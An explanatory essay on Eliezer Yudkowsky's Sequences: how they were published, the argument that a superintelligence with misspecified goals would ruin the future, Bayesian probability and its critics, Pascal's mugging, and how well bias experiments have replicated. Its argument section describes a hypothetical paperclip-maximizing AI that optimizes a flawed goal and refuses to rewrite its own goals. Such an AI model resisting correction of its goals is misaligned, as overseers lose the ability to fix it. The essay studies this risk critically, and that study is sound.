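# The Rationalist Essays of 2006 to 2009 and the Case for Concern about AI

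## What the essays are and the argument about AI they build

The Sequences are several hundred essays on reasoning, science, ethics and artificial intelligence that the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on two blogs between 2006 and 2009. Their subjects include the arithmetic of probability and the evolutionary origins of boredom. A large share of them support the conclusion that a machine far more intelligent than people would destroy nearly everything people care about, unless its builders gave it goals that matched human values in detail.

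Yudkowsky wrote the essays while he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On his home page, he describes it as a small charity funded mainly by individual donations. The institute focused mainly on what he called Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligent machine whose goals are good for humanity.

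### Publication

The first of the two blogs, Overcoming Bias, opened in November 2006. Its other main writer was Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces him as an economist at George Mason University and an associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Bias" is the psychologist's word for a systematic mistake in human thinking. The blog's stated purpose, as quoted by a reader who blogged as nameandnature (2008), was to learn the common patterns of error and then "work around them ourselves, or build social structures for smarter groups". The same reader noted that Yudkowsky was heavily invested in ideas about Friendly AI, but thought the posts worth reading even for people who found those ideas silly.

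By his own account, Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009 and drew around a quarter of a million page views a month. He kept this pace partly to make himself write faster. In *Why I'm Blooking*, written in September 2007, he explained that a single paper took him four months of full-time work because he kept going back to adjust what he had already written, while he wrote emails about as fast as he could type. A daily deadline forced him to publish a post after one to three hours. He intended the posts as raw material for a book, though he made no promises.

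In 2009 he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and copied his old posts there as its first content. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, attributes the move to the widening range of topics on Overcoming Bias. Sources disagree about the month. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives February 2009. In Slate Star Codex's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander first remembered March 11, then settled on about March 5. The EA Forum's entry on the site also gives early March.

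The name "Sequences" comes from the themed series that included about half of the essays, according to the Alignment Forum's index of the originals. The name is slightly misleading, because the essays refer to one another so often that Yudkowsky posted a graph of which ones depended on which, and new readers complained that they had no obvious place to start. To address this, Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the material into an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. His announcement lists 333 essays from 2006 to 2009, 58 of which had belonged to no named series, along with five older pieces from Yudkowsky's website. The book is about 600,000 words long, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

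The book has 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, in six parts. "Map and Territory" is about belief and evidence, and "How to Actually Change Your Mind" is about the ways people avoid changing their minds. "The Machine in the Ghost" covers evolution, goals and the use of words. "Mere Reality" covers physics and consciousness, "Mere Goodness" is about ethics, and "Becoming Stronger" combines autobiography with advice to a community of readers. In a new preface, Yudkowsky wrote that he now thought he had done many things in the project "completely wrong".

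### The motive, and two chapters in an academic book

According to LessWrong's history page, Yudkowsky, who worked on AI, spent two years writing about errors of reasoning because he hoped to find and train other researchers. He had started a mailing list around 2001 and grew frustrated with people there who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence), failed, and withdrew to do AI safety research directly. When that research went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the skills he thought it required.

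Members of the community wrote that account years later, and *Why I'm Blooking* does not mention recruiting researchers. Better evidence comes from two chapters Yudkowsky drafted before the blog existed. He sent them to several mailing lists in June 2006, and in the covering email, *Two draft papers*, he told anyone planning to read both to start with the one on biases. The chapters appeared in July 2008 in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that also covers nuclear war, terrorism and engineered disease.

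Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* surveys experimental psychology for people who have to estimate the risk of disasters. He begins by observing that hardly anyone would choose to destroy the world, so if it happens, it will probably be by mistake. He then goes through the kinds of mistake that psychologists have documented.

In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) applies the same thought to machines. He argues that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is survivable if the builders are aware of their ignorance. In his view, the obvious route to catastrophe is a team wrongly believing that its system will be friendly. He again recommends reading the biases chapter first, because many biases grow stronger when information is sparse, and information about future AI is very sparse.

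Yudkowsky's use of one experiment shows how closely he joined the two subjects. The psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent computer, "Uncomp", whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they slipped into treating Uncomp as something like a person, in one place and doing one thing at a time. The tendency was weaker than among people told stories about God, but still strong. Yudkowsky concluded that people who sincerely believe an AI would be unlike a human will still picture one that is like a human. The experiment is evidence about how people imagine a machine, not about how a real machine would behave.

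### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all of that work. The idea that AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence is older than the essays. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

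In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital F, as a technical term for a benevolent AI. The word refers to what the machine's actions do for people, so a machine with charming manners could still fail to be Friendly.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An agent with such a function chooses the action whose expected score is highest, where the expected score of an action a is

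EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

that is, the score U of each outcome o, multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and added up over all the outcomes. Suppose the score is the number of paperclips in existence. One action is certain to make 10 paperclips, and another has an even chance of making 30 or none. The second has an expected score of 15, so the agent takes it. The formula puts no limit on what U may count, and the essays' stock example of a dangerous machine, the paperclip maximizer, is an extremely capable agent with exactly this U.

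An agent's terminal values are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental values are the things it wants as a means to something else. For the paperclip maximizer, paperclips are terminal, while steel and electricity are instrumental. People often want for its own sake something that another agent would want only as a means. For example, any competent agent will try new things for a while to find out which works best, but humans still want novelty after that because repetition bores them.

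Yudkowsky also used the term "optimization process", or "optimizer", for anything that steers the world toward outcomes of a particular kind, whether or not it thinks. Natural selection is one, since it produces working eyes and wings without any mind, and a planning AI would be another.

### The argument in steps

In January 2009, near the end of the daily posting, Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* and named the statement that relied on more of his earlier posts than any other. "Any Future not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance", it begins, "from human morals and metamorals will contain almost nothing of worth." Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals, as when someone gives up a prejudice because it conflicts with their sense of fairness. He put the share of his Overcoming Bias posts behind the statement at 75%, and left the job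 of drawing up "the whole diagram" for some other week. Pieced together from the essays and the two chapters, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs should follow evidence. Someone who learns a new fact should change their confidence by the amount that probability theory prescribes, however unwelcome the result. Yudkowsky thought this discipline especially necessary for AI, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to read off a yearly risk, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes.

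2. Human judgement errs in known ways. People estimate how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Humanity has never gone extinct, so no examples come to mind, and Yudkowsky expected people to underrate the danger for that reason.

3. Minds are physical processes. Thinking is something that suitably arranged matter does, which means that machines can do it too, and that human brains are one arrangement among a great many. In the AI chapter he pictured a huge map of possible minds with all of humanity inside a tiny circle in one corner. A further consequence is that no spirit sits behind an AI's program, free to look its goals over and pick kinder ones.

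4. Goals do not follow from intelligence. Old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. An insect-like alien with advanced genetics could perhaps re-engineer itself to find women attractive, Yudkowsky remarked, but it would have no wish to. A paperclip maximizer able to rewrite its own goals would likewise judge the rewrite by the number of paperclips it led to, and decline. He later called this claim the orthogonality thesis. When he pressed it on the economist Bryan Caplan in a debate, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to be sure about.

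5. Human values are a complex product of evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring, and what it built along the way was a jumble of separate drives, among them curiosity, affection and the dislike of repetition. People now follow these for their own sake. A different process would have produced a different jumble, or something much simpler.

6. Simple specifications of those values fail. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to bring about the feelings that people most enjoy. The machine could supply the feeling of having made a discovery, or of having helped a friend, where there was no discovery and no friend. Most people would say that something had gone badly wrong, but the instruction contained nothing to rule it out.

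7. A powerful optimizer acting on a failed specification ruins the future. Anything missing from the utility function counts for nothing when the machine chooses, so the machine will give it up for even a tiny gain in score. An agent with every human value except boredom might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky held that several human values are like this, so that losing any one of them would be enough, a claim he defended by imagining each of them removed in turn.

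A reader of the biases chapter should be wary of an argument with seven steps. Yudkowsky reports there that people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all occur. If the events are independent, that chance is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. This worry seems to have come up at once in the comments under *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky answered that his argument was not that kind of chain. He compared it to explaining why a randomly chosen lottery ticket will not win to someone whose brain keeps producing new reasons why it will. "The core problem is simple", he wrote: if the information that picks out good futures disappears, so do the good futures. On this view, most of the 75% consists of replies to objections.

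The answer is partly convincing. Much of the material on evidence, bias and physics clears away mistakes, and the conclusion could be true even if some of that material were wrong. But the claims about goals and values must all hold, and so must the unstated assumption in the seven steps that a single agent will gain an overwhelming advantage over everything else and keep it. One commenter in the same thread accepted that relentlessly optimizing a badly chosen goal would probably produce a dull universe, but pointed out that a single goal can dominate like that only if one agent has such an advantage. If many agents kept competing, the outcome might be quite different. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to give one agent that advantage, and he and Hanson argued about this at length. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, almost certainly Hanson, replied that he had read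 and considered all of the posts and still disagreed with the "grand conclusion".

The steps rest on very different kinds of support. The rule about evidence rests on mathematical theorems, which are secure, and any dispute is over how far they apply to human belief. Yudkowsky based his claims about errors of judgement on published experiments, which other laboratories can repeat, sometimes with different results. He argued that minds are physical largely through thought experiments, with a long discussion of quantum mechanics. He supported his claims about human values with analogies to evolution and detailed descriptions of good and bad futures, and he used counterexamples to argue against simple specifications. He also used his own history as evidence, since he had once believed that a superintelligence would work out the right goals unaided. Finally, he made forecasts about how people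 would come to build AI, which can be checked against what has happened since 2009.

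## Probability theory as the standard for belief

Bayes's theorem is the rule behind most of what the Sequences teach about evidence. It gives the probability that a person should assign to a claim A after making an observation X:

P(A | X) = P(X | A) × P(A) / [P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(X | A) is the probability of the observation if the claim is true. P(A) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the observation, and P(A | X) is the posterior, its probability after the observation.

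Yudkowsky taught the theorem with a medical example in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an older tutorial from his website that the 2015 book reprints in shortened form. Among women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of the women without it. According to the tutorial, most doctors who hear these figures put the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer at 70% to 80%. Counting out 10,000 women gives the right answer:

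| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results have cancer, which is 7.8%. Healthy women outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so false positives far outnumber true ones. If only one woman in a million had the disease, a positive result would raise a woman's chance of having it to only about one in 120,000.

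A negative result lowers the probability from 1% to 20 in 8,970, or 0.22%. Before the test, a woman has a 10.3% chance of a positive result and an 89.7% chance of a negative one. Weighted by those chances, the two possible posteriors average out to the prior:

0.103 × 7.8% + 0.897 × 0.22% ≈ 1%

For any claim and any observation, the prior probability must equal the average of the possible posterior probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), and LessWrong's reference entry gives its standard name as the law of total expectation. His example came from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee complained in 1631 that judges took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches pretend to be good. Both observations cannot raise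 the probability of guilt, because the average of the resulting probabilities would then be higher than the prior.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023). Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% cannot consistently expect more than a 2% chance of later seeing evidence that justifies a 50% belief, because 2% of 50% is already 1%. People who are sure that they will be much more worried once AI is more capable should be more worried now.

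### The strength of evidence

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives, 80% by 9.6%, or 8.33. It measures how strongly the result indicates cancer. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 8.33 gives 8.33 to 99, which is 7.8% again. The tutorial adds two more tests, with ratios of 18 and 3.5. A woman who tests positive on all three has odds of cancer of about 5.3 to 1, or an 84% chance, provided the tests don't tend to give wrong results for the same women.

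An observation is strong evidence for a claim when it would be very unlikely if the claim were false. Rain almost always wets the grass, but wet grass is weak evidence of rain in a garden with a sprinkler. Yudkowsky used this point to fit the philosophy of Karl Popper into probability theory. Popper held that experiments can refute a scientific theory but never confirm it. When a theory predicts a result correctly, some rival theories usually predict it as well, so the likelihood ratio is modest. A result that the theory almost rules out can count against it by 10,000 to 1. On this account, refutation is usually much stronger than confirmation, but both follow the same rule.

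In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody should be completely certain of anything. A probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, so no finite amount of evidence can raise a lower probability to 1. No evidence can raise a probability of 0 either, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and the result is still 0. He admitted that mathematicians would have to prove some standard theorems again without assuming that the probabilities of all possibilities add up to 1. Cromwell's rule, a milder version of this advice from statistics, is to keep 0 and 1 in the mathematics but avoid assigning them to claims about the world.

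*Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* is about beliefs that make no difference to what anyone should expect to observe, and so have a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever happens. In one example, two people argue over whether a tree that falls with nobody near makes a sound, though both expect a recorder left beside it to pick up the same thing. In another, a student learns that a novelist is "post-utopian" and that post-utopians show "colonial alienation", and can pass a quiz on this without expecting anything in particular from the novels. Knowing the strength of gravity and the height of a 120-metre building, however, lets a person predict that a dropped bowling ball will land about five seconds later. Yudkowsky also accepted beliefs about things people cannot see, such as atoms, because they lead to predictions. Judging beliefs by their predictions works best for factual questions.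 A claim about what would make a future good does not obviously predict any observation, so the essays' later claims about value need other support.

### Simplicity

Bayes's theorem requires a prior. As a general source of priors, Yudkowsky used a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. English sentences are a poor guide to simplicity because familiar words can hide complexity. "Thor threw a lightning bolt" is short, but Thor has a mind, and a program that simulated a mind would be much longer than one that simulated the equations of electricity.

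*Occam's Razor* measures an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its predictions. In Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, a program L bits long gets a prior of (1/2)^L, so each extra bit halves the prior. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, the hypothesis that someone fixed it to give exactly this sequence predicts the data 64 times better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But a program needs six extra bits to specify the sequence, which cuts its prior by a factor of 64 and cancels the advantage. Saying that a witch did it also fails, because the speaker must still describe in full what the witch did. Yudkowsky later used this measure to choose between interpretations of quantum theory.

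### Why beliefs should follow these rules

Yudkowsky's main mathematical support was a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Another physicist, E. T. Jaynes, based his textbook *Probability Theory* on it. Jaynes imagined designing a robot that reasons from incomplete information. He required the robot to represent plausibility with real numbers, agree roughly with common sense, and reason consistently. Consistency meant using all the relevant evidence, reaching the same answer by every valid route, and treating equivalent states of knowledge alike. He concluded that the robot must reason by the rules of probability.

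The original proof had a gap. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern described a system of beliefs about a finite set of possibilities. The system satisfies Cox's two basic requirements, and smooth functions link its beliefs, but the beliefs cannot be converted into probabilities. Mathematicians can repair the theorem by adding assumptions, for example that degrees of belief can take infinitely many values. Halpern found all the repairs he examined "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

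A later theorem avoids most of these assumptions. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does not even assume that plausibilities are numbers. He requires that:

- logically equivalent statements are equally plausible;
- defining a new symbol changes nothing;
- irrelevant information changes nothing;
- if A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

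Van Horn proves from these that the probability of a statement is the share of possible cases in which it is true. If all someone knows is that it is raining or windy or both, there are three possible cases and it is raining in two of them, so the probability of rain is 2/3. The theorem assumes that a person can write all their background knowledge as true-or-false statements. Van Horn leaves open whether vague tendencies can be written that way.

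A separate argument is based on betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on betting odds (Terenin and Draper, 2015, *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox–Jaynes Derivation of Probability*). Suppose a person believes there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. This person will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Someone can sell this person both tickets for $1.20. Only one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A Dutch book is possible exactly when the prices break the rules of probability.

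The Dutch book argument assumes that a person will buy or sell any bet at a single price. A cautious person might pay at most 30 cents for a ticket and sell it for no less than 80, and so avoid a guaranteed loss. The basic version also covers only beliefs held at one moment. Extending it to learning from evidence requires assuming that the bookmaker knows in advance how the person plans to revise their beliefs.

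Similar arguments apply to choices. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a small fee for each trade and end up with the fruit they started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximizing an expected score. One axiom is that the person can rank every pair of options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid such losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. His objection weakens the claim that any sufficiently capable AI must behave like the utility maximizer in the essays, but it does not affect the danger from an AI that does behave that way.

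### Objections

The most familiar difficulty is choosing priors. In his tutorial, Yudkowsky jokes that scientists settle priors by an annual vote, then explains that priors can be right or wrong, like other beliefs. This is true for breast cancer, where researchers can count patients, but there is no such count of planets that have built a superintelligence. If two people agree that some evidence favours an AI catastrophe by 10 to 1, but one starts with a probability of 50% and the other with 0.1%, they end at about 91% and 1%.

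Solomonoff's measure does not settle such disagreements, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing languages adds no more than a fixed number of bits to any explanation, but 100 extra bits would lower an explanation's prior by a factor of about 10^30. A great deal of data would overcome even that, but there is little data about superintelligence. Bayesians reply that every method of inference rests on assumptions and that theirs makes people state them. This is a good reason to write priors down, though two people who write down different priors may still disagree.

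Exact Bayesian reasoning is also impossible in practice. Three hundred yes-or-no questions have 2^300 possible combinations of answers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could carry out Solomonoff induction over all programs, even with unlimited time. Yudkowsky answered that Bayes's theorem sets an upper limit on what anyone can learn from evidence, much as thermodynamics limits the work an engine can do. Engineers find the thermodynamic limit useful even though no engine reaches it. But a person with an hour to think cannot tell from the Bayesian limit alone which shortcut to use.

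A related problem is that Jaynes's robot would have to be certain of every provable theorem from the start. This follows from his requirement that logically equivalent statements be equally plausible, even when proving them equivalent would take "immense mathematical labor." Mathematicians are uncertain about unproved claims, and usually have sensible reasons for leaning one way or the other.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI gave a partial solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a true statement is eventually worth a dollar and the share's current price is treated as the statement's probability. Their algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If traders could gain by always buying statements of a certain form, the price of those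 statements would rise until the opportunity was gone. Prices therefore come to reflect mathematical patterns before anyone proves them. For a digit of pi too far along to calculate in time, shares in each of the ten possible values end up at about 10 cents. This relaxes the Dutch book argument, since a reasoner has to avoid only the losing bets that someone could feasibly find. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the guarantees apply only in the long run.

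David Chapman, a former AI researcher, made a different objection in *Probability theory does not extend logic*. He agreed that probability extends propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". But modern mathematics uses predicate logic, which also has "for all" and "there exists" and can describe relations between things. His example was the claim that every vertebrate has exactly one father. If a DNA test strongly suggests that one animal has two, confidence in the general claim should fall, but a theory that treats each statement as an indivisible whole cannot connect the test result to the claim. Chapman added that no general theory yet lets people mix probabilities and quantifiers freely, and that neither probability theory nor predicate logic explains where a person gets a model of the world.

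Brian Blais replied in *Probability Does Extend Logic* that he could find no specific logical conclusion that could not be reached with probability, and that most of the complaint was about notation. He has a good case for a finite world. Van Horn explains that "for all" then becomes a series of "ands". If there are only three animals, "every animal has one father" means that the first has one, and the second, and the third. Infinite worlds are harder, although the prices in logical induction cover statements with "for all" and "there exists". Chapman is right that probability theory is not a complete account of rationality. His point about where models come from is the most serious for the AI argument, because people disagree about which possible futures to consider as well as how likely each one is.

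Working statisticians are often less attached to one school than the essays suggest. According to *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's book, the view of probability as an extension of logic first came under attack in the mid-nineteenth century. Its main rival, frequentism, defines probability as how often something happens over many repetitions. A drug regulator may want a procedure that rarely approves useless drugs, whatever anyone believed beforehand, and frequentist methods offer that kind of guarantee. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that even good Bayesian work involves testing a model against data and discarding it when it fails, a step Bayes's theorem does not cover. Committed Bayesians answer that their theory explains when frequentist methods work, and that discarding a model means taking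 seriously a hypothesis that was missing from the original list. Yet Jaynes himself wrote that neither approach is "universally applicable", and that Bayesian methods need a problem developed enough to have a model, a set of hypotheses and priors.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

A Bayesian uses a probability to describe what a person knows, so anyone can assign one to an event that will happen once or never. A strict frequentist considers "the probability that AI will destroy humanity" meaningless, because nobody can repeat the century and count how often it happens. The Bayesian view let Yudkowsky and his readers discuss an AI catastrophe in numbers, weigh it against other risks, and ask what evidence should change their minds.

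Many people object that a precise figure suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Chapman thought that sometimes the most a person can honestly say is that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Scott Alexander argued against this in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. In his example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that is probably biased, if nobody knows which way.

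The probabilities for the two coins diverge once there is evidence. If the biased coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, one head raises the chance of another to 82%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. A Bayesian can therefore express ignorance through how easily a probability would change, without giving a range. Chapman conceded that the rival systems, which do use ranges, seem to add complexity without working better in practice. This supports using single numbers, but it does not make any particular number reliable. The future of AI looks more like the early, exploratory problems for which Jaynes thought Bayesian methods were not yet ready.

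### Pascal's mugging

When people multiply probabilities by stakes, very large stakes can dominate the result. Yudkowsky described the problem in October 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill an enormous number of people unless given five dollars.

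Suppose the victim would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of one death. Paying the mugger is then worthwhile whenever the expected number of deaths exceeds 10^-6. If he threatens 1,000 people and the victim gives the story a probability of 10^-12, the expected number is 10^-9, and the victim should refuse. The mugger then raises the threat to 10^30 people. Even if the victim lowers the probability to 10^-20, the expected number of deaths is 10 billion.

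Occam's razor does not help, because huge numbers can have short descriptions. In the arrow notation that Yudkowsky used, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. The mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each extra arrow adds little to the length of the description, so it lowers the prior probability only modestly but vastly increases the number of people threatened.

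Yudkowsky was sure that he would not pay the mugger, but he did not know which principle justified refusing. Hanson suggested that if so many people existed, hardly any of them could be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest, so the probability that the threat is real should fall as the number of people threatened rises. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number, but the threat becomes so improbable that no evidence a person could see in a lifetime would be enough to confirm it. Some philosophers instead limit how bad an outcome can be, which means that beyond some point extra deaths hardly count. Others ignore probabilities below some threshold, though any choice of threshold is arbitrary.

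Critics have said that concern about AI is a mugging of this kind. Dylan Matthews said so in Vox in 2015, criticizing an argument by Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom had estimated that the future could contain at least 10^16 lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. On these numbers, almost any effort against extinction, even one very unlikely to succeed, appears to do more good than almost any other charity.

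Yudkowsky rejected this way of arguing for his own cause. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he complained that when people hear of a huge payoff, they assume its probability is tiny. In 2013 he disowned any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast stake to justify work on extinction risks, since he thought an AI catastrophe was likely. Many less worried researchers also think the chance is more than negligible. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born.

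The difficulty arises again for an individual donor, whose money might lower the risk by one part in a billion. One vote also almost never decides an election, but few people think that voting is like paying the mugger. Each voter has a small chance of changing an outcome that voters together certainly decide. A donor to AI safety can make the same argument only if the combined work of everyone in the field has a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

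## Psychology experiments on biased judgement

Probability theory sets a standard for belief. From the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured how far people fall short of it. They explained many of the errors by heuristics, quick ways of judging that usually work but sometimes mislead. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter drafted two years before it was published, applied their work to human extinction. Yudkowsky told doubtful readers that psychologists had already tested the obvious objections and found the results "robust". From about 2011, psychologists began repeating famous experiments with many more people, and many of the results did not replicate. Of the seven findings that matter most in the essays, five have held up, one is weaker than Yudkowsky described, and one has not held up.

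### Findings that held up

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 undergraduates a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy, and thought the students were judging how closely each answer matched the description of Linda.

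To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also tested 103 hospital doctors. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. In another experiment, 125 students bet real money on the rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Most (65%) bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version of the Linda problem, with 36% getting it wrong.

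Researchers have replicated the Linda result, though the size of the effect depends on the conditions. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chandrashekar and colleagues that found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that fewer people made the mistake when a correct answer earned them a little money, and fewer still when they could discuss the question in groups.

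Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65 (Yudkowsky's chapter gives the lower number as 15). They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median guesses were 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues retested thirteen psychological findings with more than 6,000 people in the first Many Labs project. They used different anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and found larger effects than the original experimenters had.

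The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting work to take less time than it does. In 1994 Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The average forecast was 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students took 55.5 days on average. Cost estimates can be too low as well. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2002 that nearly nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than planned. They blamed promoters for deliberately giving low figures, so their result is only partly evidence of an honest mistake.

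In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and let them test other sets of three until they were sure what the rule was. Only six were right the first time they announced a rule. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order, but someone who guessed "add two each time" would try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and stop. Later experimenters have found similar success rates but disagree more about the explanation. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that trying cases you expect to fit is often a good way to find mistakes. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than most people's guess.

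In his 1950s experiments on social pressure, Solomon Asch placed one student in a group of actors and asked each person to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, all the actors gave the same wrong answer. About three-quarters of the 123 students went along at least once, and roughly 37% of all the students' answers on those rounds were wrong, although people working alone almost never made a mistake. Students conformed much less when one actor gave the right answer, and Yudkowsky concluded that one person who speaks up can help many others. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 and got 33% wrong answers, or 25% when they paid for correct ones.

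### Scope insensitivity

In *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that people would pay about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds ($80, $78 and $88). He suggested that this is because they picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how that image makes them feel.

The figures come from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it expected the government to use similar surveys to calculate damages. Researchers gave questionnaires to 1,205 people in two shopping malls in Georgia, and asked for the most their households would pay each year in higher prices to cover the ponds with nets. The three averages were as Yudkowsky reported, and the median was $25 in every group. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the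 survey to pass this simple test.

Some details make the result less strange. The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the region's migratory waterfowl. The population was 8.5 million birds, so all three losses looked small to anyone who paid attention to the percentages. Each shopper also saw only one of the three numbers. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, noted in 2010 that buyers in real markets can compare what is on offer, and that surveys which let people compare several levels tend to find more sensitivity to size. Households also have limited budgets, so nobody should expect payments to rise a hundredfold when the number of birds does.

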